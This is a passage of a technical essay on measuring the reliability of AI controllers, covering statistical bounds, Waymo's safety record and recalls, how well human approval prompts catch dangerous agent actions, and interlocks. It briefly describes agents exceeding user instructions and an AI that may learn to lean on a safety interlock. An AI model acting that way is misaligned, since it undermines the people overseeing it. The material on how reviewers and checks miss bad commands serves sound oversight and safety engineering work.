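Yokogawa's first trial ran for 840 hours without a failure, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/840, or about 0.0036 failures per hour. That is compatible with a failure every 280 hours, or roughly every 12 days. Showing that the rate is below 0.00001 per hour (one failure in about 11 years) takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years at one plant. A single failure during that time raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

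Running 34 plants for a year gives as many operating hours as running one plant for 34 years, but the evidence is equivalent only if the plants run the same controller, face conditions like those the claim covers, and fail independently.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, worked out the consequences for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a single system would have to run for about 340,000 years. They also examined two shortcuts. One extrapolates from the falling rate at which testers find and fix faults, but nobody can check that the trend continues to failure rates too low to measure. The other runs several separately written programs and takes the majority result. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours would rarely fail together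 if their failures were independent, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often the programs fail together takes as long as testing the combined system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone with no prior view, who treats all failure rates as equally likely, will after t clean hours put the chance of another x clean hours at

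t / (t + x).

For x = t, this is one half, so after 840 clean hours such a person would give the plant an even chance of another 840, and only a 9% chance of getting through the following year. Engineers normally know more than this, so these estimates are pessimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that the extra confidence must come from that other knowledge, not from the operating hours.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, does the corresponding calculation for road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the rate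 is similar to that of human drivers, because the estimate requires roughly a hundred deaths.

### How much earlier evidence can help

Before a system enters operation, design reviews, proofs and validated simulator tests usually give its owner some reason to expect few failures. Bayesian statistics can combine that expectation with the operating record, but the method normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those probabilities.

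Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the approach that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits them. Suppose they are confident to degree θ that the rate is at most ε, and want to claim that it is at most a larger value, p. After n clean hours, the worst-case confidence in the claim is

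θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Suppose the claim is that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. If earlier evidence gives 90% confidence in a rate ten times better than that, 83,000 hours without a failure raise confidence in the claim to 95%. That is almost three-quarters less than the 300,000 hours needed without earlier evidence. If the earlier evidence gives only 50% confidence, the requirement is about 327,000 hours, slightly more than with no earlier evidence. This can happen because the worst case puts all the remaining probability on failure rates just above the limit, which take many hours of operation to rule out.

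If the earlier evidence supports only the claimed rate (ε = p), the formula gives a confidence of θ for every n. With θ at 90%, confidence stays at 90% even after a century of operation without failure. Operating experience can raise it only if the assessors already have reason to believe that the system is comfortably better than claimed. A simulator can supply that reason only if someone has validated the simulator.

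### When the controller changes

All these calculations assume that the system doesn't change. If developers retrain an AI every month, each version runs for only about 720 hours, which gives a bound of about 0.0042 failures per hour however many years the AI has been in use. Updates to a hosted language model have the same effect, and the owner may not learn of them. Even a small change can matter, because retraining adjusts values throughout a neural network and can alter its behaviour in situations the developers weren't trying to change.

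An old version's operating record does not necessarily apply to the new version. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly better.

An invented example shows why. The old controller is equally likely to be flawless or to fail once per 100 hours on average. The new one is flawless if the old one was, and otherwise fails once per 1,000 hours on average, so it is never worse. The new controller then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The old flaw would almost certainly have caused a failure in that time, so an assessor who starts from the old distribution concludes that the new controller is flawless. But the improvement made any remaining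 flaw harder to find. A controller that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of running that long without failing, so there is still a 27% chance that the new controller is flawed.

Some evidence gathered before a change still applies afterward, within limits. If the change affects only the AI, the record of an interlock that shares no software with it remains valid. Engineers can also run the old and new versions on last year's log. If the new version gives the same command in 99.5% of 35,040 decisions, about 175 decisions differ, few enough to review one by one. But once a differing command takes effect, the plant moves into conditions that the log doesn't contain.

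Owners can also treat the releases as the sample. If fifty releases in a row introduce no serious new fault, the same 3/n rule gives a chance of no more than about 6% that the next one will. This assumes the next release is similar to the earlier ones in size and testing. At 6%, a team that updates the system every week would still introduce about three serious faults a year.

### 271 million driverless miles

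No other AI that controls machines in public has an operating record comparable to that of driverless cars, and the largest published record belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
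|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The comparison is carefully designed. Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires from every operator. The human figures come from police reports, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injuries, the benchmark also accounts for the estimated 32% of human crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the injury reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

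The published numbers imply that the serious-injury figure rests on only three crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. A crash counts as serious only when a police report confirms it, and crashes whose reports haven't arrived remain "unknown". If six of those proved serious, the reduction would still be 84%.

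Waymo reports an injury rate 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmarks differ. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49.

Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, with nobody inside to injure. This probably explains part of the injury reduction but not most of it, since airbag deployments fell by the same percentage and depend much less on how many people are in the car. Rear-end injury crashes fell least, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. There were 88 of them where the benchmark predicts 169, compared with 15 injury crashes at intersections where it predicts 404.

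Independent support comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The institute also criticises the data. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so anyone who calculates Waymo's crash rate depends on mileage that the company publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so their crash rates are unknown. Crash counts alone are misleading because they can rise when a fleet drives more. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

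The evidence that these cars do better than the average driver on city streets is strong for ordinary crashes but still thin for deaths. They have driven almost the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and even at the human rate only about three would be expected over that distance.

The total also spans many software versions. If one release drove 20 million miles without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be 0.15 per million miles, not far below the human rate of 0.21. The combined record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops and operates its cars than about the software they run today.

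### Failures that the mileage did not predict

Waymo tests its software over billions of simulated miles before release, but its cars have still failed on the road in ways that neither the simulations nor the crash statistics revealed in time.

The best-documented case concerns school buses, which American drivers must stop for when the bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces its cars' failure to stay stopped to a software release of August 20, 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and as a result a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues,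 *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*) covered 56.7 million miles, all driven before that release, so this fault could not have appeared in its data.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17. The recall report lists 12 related traffic citations, the last on November 14, and no collisions, so the fix appeared to have worked.

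However, the school buses' own cameras provided conflicting evidence. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 23 illegal passes by January, and a district spokesperson said they had continued after the recall (Education Week (2026)). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry has not yet established that the fix was inadequate.

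NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes a later incident with a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A record that counts only failures with the original software cause would omit this incident, although the danger to a child crossing the road is the same. Telemetry should therefore count failures by outcome first, then sort them by cause.

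Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the offence and act on it. Miles driven on streets without school buses provide no evidence about how often the cars pass them illegally, so we need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. A thousand encounters without an illegal pass would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate per encounter.

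An update created the school-bus fault, but a flaw can also exist for years before conditions expose it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating envelope, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood.

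A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 darkened traffic lights across the city. Many Waymo cars stopped in the road, adding to the congestion until the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the fleet as a whole sent requests faster than staff could answer, a problem that no single car had.

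Suppose the staff can answer 90 requests a minute and the outage produces 150 a minute. After half an hour, 1,800 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 20 minutes. A test of one car at one dark signal would pass every time. Earlier mileage is also weak evidence, because the delay depends on fleet size and on how many cars need help at once. Failures with a shared cause also violate the 3/n rule's assumption of independence.

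On freeways, the same kind of failure recurred after a remedy. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had entered closed construction zones. The company reported more than a dozen such incursions to NHTSA in June and resumed the service later in the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company paused freeway service in other states too. Waymo said the Route 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On November 30, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars over entering closed freeway lanes and failing to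 stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

Waymo's good crash record doesn't conflict with the ban, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and driving into a construction zone without hitting anyone isn't a crash. The department now wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond properly. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with the same software in which the car stayed out every time. Three cars reaching the same closure within minutes would count as little more than one encounter. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which is a reasonable way to collect such encounters if it counts every time a specialist had to steer away.

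## Human approvals as evidence

The remote worker who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals in effect approved the car's next move. A log of that exchange would correctly record that a person made the decision, but the car still passed the bus. Even so, asking a person first is the most common safeguard for AI agents, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The value of asking depends on what the person approved, what information they had, and how often they would also have approved a bad command.

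### Three kinds of approval

In the cooling plant, an operator may approve a single command, such as raising the setpoint to 9 °C at 2 p.m. An engineer may approve a change to the controller, such as a retrained model or a wider range of permitted setpoints. A manager may approve a deployment, after which the AI sends commands that nobody approves individually.

| What the person approves | What a complete record proves | What it leaves open |
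|---|---|---|
| A command: 9 °C at 2 p.m. | The operator accepted this value at this time, with these readings on the screen | Whether the rooms will stay dry |
| A change: model version 12 replaces version 11 | A named engineer accepted this version after seeing these test results | Whether the tests covered the conditions version 12 will meet |
| A deployment: the AI controls the setpoint from June to September | A manager with the authority to do so accepted the remaining risk on this evidence | Whether the evidence was sound |

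An approval record that omits what the operator saw on the screen shows who is responsible, but not whether that person could have spotted a problem. Approvals also go out of date. If a network fault delays the 9 °C command until 4 p.m., the operator's decision is based on humidity readings that are two hours old. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer the exact action that will run and checking again if its details change after the review. A plant would also need an expiry time on each approval.

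Owners who treat a deployment approval as evidence can easily count the same test results twice. If the manager approved deployment because the simulator tests and the shadow operation went well, the approval adds nothing to those results. It is separate evidence only if the manager or an adviser looked for faults that the tests would have missed.

### How much an approval should raise confidence

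The weight of an approval depends on how much more readily the reviewer approves safe commands than unsafe ones. This is the likelihood ratio:

odds of safe after approval = odds of safe before × P(approve given safe) / P(approve given unsafe).

Suppose 99% of an AI's commands are safe, so the odds that a given command is safe are 99 to 1. A reviewer who approves 99% of safe commands and 90% of unsafe ones is 1.1 times as likely to approve a safe command as an unsafe one. Approval therefore raises the odds to about 109 to 1, and confidence that the command is safe rises from 99% to 99.1%. If the reviewer instead approved only 10% of unsafe commands, the ratio would be 9.9, and approval would raise confidence from 99% to 99.9%.

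Out of 10,000 commands, 100 of them unsafe, the careless reviewer lets 90 unsafe commands through and the careful one lets 10 through. Their overall approval rates are 98.9% and 98.1%, so the owner could hardly tell them apart without knowing which commands were unsafe. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports a test of a decision aid for docking ships in which two research operators accepted 14 of 16 recommendations as issued. That count shows how often they agreed with the system, but not how often they would have caught a bad recommendation.

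The display also limits the ratio. If a safe command and an unsafe one look the same on the screen, the ratio is 1 however careful the reviewer is. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent whose user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, but the prompt doesn't show what the file contains. A chiller operator could have the same problem with an AI that raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C at a time. Each request looks small, but four approvals take the water from 7 °C to 9 °C.

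### How often people catch bad proposals

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposals each, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the bad proposals and 91.7% of the good ones. With the most informative display, they approved 24.2% of the bad proposals and 85.8% of the good ones.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action one at a time approved 40.3% of those seven and 94.1% of the actions the task required. Some may have welcomed the extra actions. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while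 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment. Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask permission for each command by default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved it 86.4% of the time. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's prompts.

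The table converts these rates into likelihood ratios and applies each to a system whose commands are 99% safe.

| Reviewers | Approved if good | Approved if bad | Ratio | Confidence after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 | 99.7% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 99.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 99.4% |
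| Anthropic, coding agent | 97% | 86.4% | 1.1 | 99.1% |

None of these groups came near the careful reviewer's 9.9, and the coding testers did about as poorly as the careless reviewer. The Anthropic ratio is approximate because it combines ordinary use with an experiment. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it was introducing an automatic check to replace these prompts. But half of the proposals in the Hossain study were bad, and a reviewer who sees one bad command in a hundred will probably be less alert than those volunteers.

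Plant operators' expertise helps them catch an AI's mistakes, but it is not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct classifications fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that in a patient-monitoring study with 450 nursing students and 12 nurses, wrong predictions misled people even when data on the same screen contradicted the predictions.

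Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave in to wrong AI suggestions in about 7% of cases.

These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table. In both studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the West Point study counted only those who then switched to the wrong advice. That count leaves out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI, but an operator in that position would still approve its bad command. Answering first may also help people resist wrong advice, since the pathologists were reluctant to abandon their first assessment. A plant could easily try this by asking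 the operator to enter a setpoint before showing the AI's proposal.

Some evidence also suggests that the problem shrinks when professionals do their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that overreliance on automated advice was weak or absent in studies where experts did realistic tasks. Many of the studies that did find overreliance used online workers with no stake in the outcome. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the theory that more automation improves routine work but leaves people worse at coping when the automation fails. It did not find that trade-off among expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator.

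Control-room experiments with AI advice are closer still to the case of a process plant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant and four groups of 23 people, one of which had AI support. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) also simulated formaldehyde production, with 47 participants, and reported that AI recommendations helped people decide and reduced their perceived workload. But the first study's participants were mostly students, and comparing people with and without AI advice only measures whether the advice helps. A plant owner who relies on approvals needs to know how often working operators approve a bad command that arrives among many good ones.

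### Volume, time and effort

Reviewers get worse as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. An operator watching six AI systems, each proposing a setpoint every 15 minutes, would reach 50 prompts in about two hours. Prompts spread over a shift may be less tiring than prompts in a burst of coding, but the operator would get 192 of them in eight hours. Reviewing them would take an hour and three-quarters at 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain and colleagues' best display.

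The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make pathologists give in to wrong advice more often, though it may have made the resulting errors larger. There were few such cases, so the study could easily have missed an effect on frequency.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving a setpoint takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, the software encourages approval.

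*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An owner should therefore not treat 500 consecutive approvals as grounds for giving the AI more authority, since they could mean either that the AI is performing well or that the operator has stopped reading the requests.

### Ways to make approvals more informative

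Better displays reduce unsafe approvals but also lead people to block more safe commands. Hossain and colleagues' best display quoted the user's original instruction and summarised the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps. At the study's rates, if 100 of 10,000 commands were unsafe, people using this display would approve 24 unsafe commands instead of 55, and block about 1,400 safe ones instead of about 825. The extra refusals are acceptable for a chiller, where a refused setpoint wastes a little electricity, but less so on a production line that stops at every refusal. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. A plain chronological log with the same facts had an unsafe approval rate of 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the best display could be due to chance.

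Explaining the AI's advice may also help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people used advice more accurately when they could see the reasoning behind it. Showing the system's confidence in its advice had no net effect. For the cooling plant, showing the operator the current humidity and the number of fully open coil valves would probably be more useful than showing "94% confident", because the operator can check those readings.

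Sorting commands by risk reduces the number of prompts only if the rules settle most cases in advance. Some of Yan's participants set their own rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked less than participants who had no rules and decided every case. A firmer scheme for the chiller might let the AI move between 7 and 8 °C freely, require approval up to 9 °C, and refuse anything higher. The operator would then see a few requests a day. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with fewer, larger decisions. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than detected errors.

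For commands that are easy to reverse, sampling may be better than approval. An engineer could examine five randomly chosen commands each day, with all the relevant readings and as much time as needed. If none of the 300 commands examined over 60 days is unsafe, the 3/n rule puts the unsafe share below 1%. Sampling provides evidence about the system as a whole, but the review comes too late to stop any individual command.

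An owner can also test the reviewers directly by planting bad proposals that cannot reach the equipment, as in the Anthropic experiment. If operators reject all 30 planted proposals, the same rule puts their rate of approving bad commands below about 10%. If they also approve 99% of safe commands, the ratio of the two approval rates is at least about 9.9. The planted proposals must resemble plausible faults, because an operator who rejects a setpoint of 90 °C may still approve 9 °C on a humid day.

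If an automatic check comes first, the human approval that follows is weaker evidence than it would be alone. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. A person reviewing only what the check had passed would therefore have stopped about 5% of the dangerous commands. People tend to miss the same dangerous commands that the software misses, so an owner cannot multiply the likelihood ratios for the check and the approval as if they were independent.

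### Approval in industrial practice

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant for PLC programming that needs more explicit permission as its actions become more consequential:

1. At the advisory level, it answers questions in text.
2. At the code level, it writes a program when the engineer asks for one.
3. At the compilation level, the engineer starts the compiler and receives its error messages.
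4. At the deployment level, the engineer confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

The demonstration used a small machine that sorts coloured metal discs. The AI system had access to the plant's signal names and existing programs, and correctly answered that no blue discs were available. The engineers still had to explain the machine's physical layout, because the signal list did not contain it.

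The ladder usefully prevents a program from reaching the machine unnoticed, but in the published example, the engineer goes straight from successful compilation to deployment. Successful compilation is weak evidence for that decision, since 40% of the PLCWorld cases whose programs passed a commercial compiler still failed or broke a safety rule. A larger plant would need a test between the third and fourth levels. Kersting and Benndorf plan a quantitative evaluation and acknowledge that it must go beyond compilation, with hardware-in-the-loop tests or expert review.

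Process plants already have a formal procedure for approving changes, called management of change. US law requires it at plants with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Before a change, the plant must set out its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The plant must also train the workers whose jobs the change affects before it restarts. The 1974 disaster at Flixborough in England shows why approval alone is not enough. Managers agreed to a temporary bypass pipe around a reactor, but nobody had calculated the sideways forces on its flexible joints. The pipe failed and the explosion killed 28 people.

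AI makes it harder to decide what counts as a change. The American rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump of the same specification. A retrained model may look like a replacement in kind because it runs on the same computer and has the same types of input and output, even though it behaves differently. The owner's procedure should therefore treat every new model version, prompt or permitted range as a change. The supplier of a hosted model would also have to announce updates in advance, because otherwise the owner would not know to start the procedure.

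In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to put an AI's recommendations through their existing change-management process. If an AI actively updates control logic, they recommend setting points at which people intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

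The agencies recognise that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, and that false alarms add to their workload. CISA therefore recommends training operators to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. The guidance sets no standard for how many bad commands a reviewer should catch, so a plant could follow it and still have an operator who approves every command.

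When an order arrives at Siemens' factory in Erlangen, Germany, an AI planner proposes ways to fulfil it, and a digital copy of the factory simulates how each would affect the workload and other orders. Леви (2026) reports in *Siemens и Nvidia готовят завод под управлением ИИ* that a person makes the final decision. These are good conditions for a meaningful approval, because the person has a few options to compare and more time than a machine operator. However, the person relies partly on the simulated results. If the digital copy leaves out a slow changeover on one machine, the AI's plan and the person's approval may both be based on that mistake.

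### Withdrawing approval during a movement

An approval can also end while a machine is acting on it, because an operator cancels it, its time limit expires or a security team blocks the AI's account. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create hazards. Suppose a robot is carrying a 20 kg casting over a walkway when its approval ends. Opening the gripper would drop the casting, and freezing the arm would leave it hanging above people. The safest response may be to finish the movement and set the casting down. In the cooling plant, an approval might end after the AI has shut down one chiller and before it starts the next. Blocking all further commands then would leave the building without cooling.

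Withdrawn authority differs from a fault because the equipment may be working perfectly, so an emergency stop can be harsher than the situation requires. An action can also be safe but no longer authorised. Engineers therefore have to plan and approve an exit for each stage of an action, such as completing it, holding still, reversing, or handing over to the conventional controller.

Some exits may already exist. PackML, a standard for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, define states for holding and stopping, and many valves have a spring that moves them to a set position when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check that these cover the cases they need. On a building network that uses BACnet, blocking the AI's account does not clear a value the AI has written into a priority slot. If that value is 9 °C, the chiller may stay at 9 °C until someone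 clears the slot. The exit plan must include clearing it, and should return the water to 7 °C in small steps so that the chiller does not trip.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing authority at random points and comparing the result with the approved exit. The test should also measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator, since the machine keeps moving in the meantime. The random points should be chosen within each type of action rather than across the whole day. If the plant switches chillers twice a day and each changeover takes three minutes, a test at a random time of day would land in a changeover about once in 240 attempts.

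## Safety cases, independent protection and the rules on evidence

An exit plan covers only the interruptions engineers have foreseen, so they use a hazard analysis to look for other dangers before they cause harm. They then write safety requirements, design protection that meets them, test it and record the results. They combine this work in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The hazard analysis comes first because an interlock designed for the wrong danger can pass every test without protecting against the real one.

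### From a hazard to a tested interlock

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a plant could do harm. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA, a hazard analysis method for control systems. Analysts take each command and ask what happens if the controller fails to send it, sends it when it is unsafe, sends it too early or too late, or ends it at the wrong moment. In the cooling plant, they might notice that the AI could write a setpoint of 0.9 °C instead of 9.0 °C. Water that cold can freeze inside the chiller and split its tubes, which releases refrigerant into the plant room.

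The search also has to cover harm that occurs when nothing is broken. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) combines three road-vehicle standards to address the risks of a neural network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor in place of a physical sensor. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 adds causes specific to AI, such as gaps in the training data. In the cooling plant, the misplaced decimal point is a malfunction, but an AI trained only on mild summers can choose badly in a heatwave and do damage without malfunctioning.

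Next, the engineers turn each hazard into a checkable requirement, such as "the chiller must not freeze more than once in 1,000 years", and design protection to meet it. A temperature interlock could stop the compressor when the water leaving the chiller falls below 3 °C. A separate pressure switch could stop the compressor when the refrigerant's pressure drops, because low pressure means the refrigerant is cold enough to freeze the water.

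The test record should describe what the tester did. Typing a false temperature into the PLC tests the program and the stop circuit, but not the sensor. Putting the sensor in ice water tests all three. If the tester records either test only as "interlock tested, passed", a reader can't tell whether it included the sensor.

### How protection changes what the AI has to prove

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often a dangerous command will get past all the protection. If the AI sends f dangerous commands a year, and two independent devices fail on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the occasions when the plant needs them, then

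harmful events per year = f × p₁ × p₂.

Suppose the AI commands a dangerously low water temperature once a year, and the temperature interlock fails on 1 demand in 100. The chiller then freezes once in 100 years, which misses the requirement of once in 1,000 years. Adding an equally reliable pressure switch reduces the rate to once in 10,000 years.

This makes the evidence much easier to collect. By the 3/n rule, showing from operation alone that the chiller freezes less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without a freeze. With the two devices in place, the owner needs only about three plant-years without a dangerous command, plus about 300 demands without a failure for each type of device. Those demands have to be spread over many devices in normal service, because 300 tests in one afternoon would not reveal faults that develop with age. (Three separate 95% bounds give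 only about 85% confidence that all three hold, so a careful owner would collect somewhat more.)

The AI no longer has to be nearly perfect at avoiding this hazard, but it must not be able to disable the protection. Safety still depends on the AI for hazards that neither device can stop, such as mould from weeks of damp air.

The multiplication is valid only if the devices fail independently. If both stop the compressor through the same relay, and that relay sticks on 1 demand in 1,000, it adds 0.001 harmful events a year. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the original answer and just over the limit. Engineers often allow for such common causes with a factor β, the share of one device's failures in which the other fails from the same cause. For two devices that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly p² + βp. With p at 0.01, a β of 10% gives the same 0.0011.

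A common cause can also make the AI issue a dangerous command and keep the interlock from blocking it. If both rely on a water sensor that sticks at 7 °C, the AI may keep commanding colder water while the interlock detects no danger. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a robot whose controller and safety layer both rely on a camera that a pallet is blocking. Independent protection therefore needs its own sensor, its own way of stopping the machine, and settings that the AI's account can't change.

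Multiplying the demand rate by an interlock's probability of failure overstates the accident rate when demands are frequent. An interlock that breaks once in 50 years and is tested every year will be out of action for an average of six months after each failure, or 1% of the time. Figures like "1 demand in 100" often come from this calculation. If the AI sends a dangerous command every day, the chiller would freeze the day after the interlock breaks, revealing the fault. The true rate is therefore about 0.02 harmful events a year, as long as someone repairs the interlock after each accident. Multiplying 365 demands by 0.01 would wrongly give 3.65 events a year.

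At that rate of demands, the annual test hardly helps, because a failed interlock will nearly always lead to an accident before the test detects the fault. Improving the AI hardly helps either, because the chiller still freezes about once in 50 years whether the AI issues ten dangerous commands a day or one a week. Owners should therefore count how often the interlock acts, even when it works every time. They should also make sure that training penalises the AI for triggering it. Otherwise, an AI that saves energy by operating close to the limit may learn to rely on the interlock as part of normal control.

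### A safety case for the chiller

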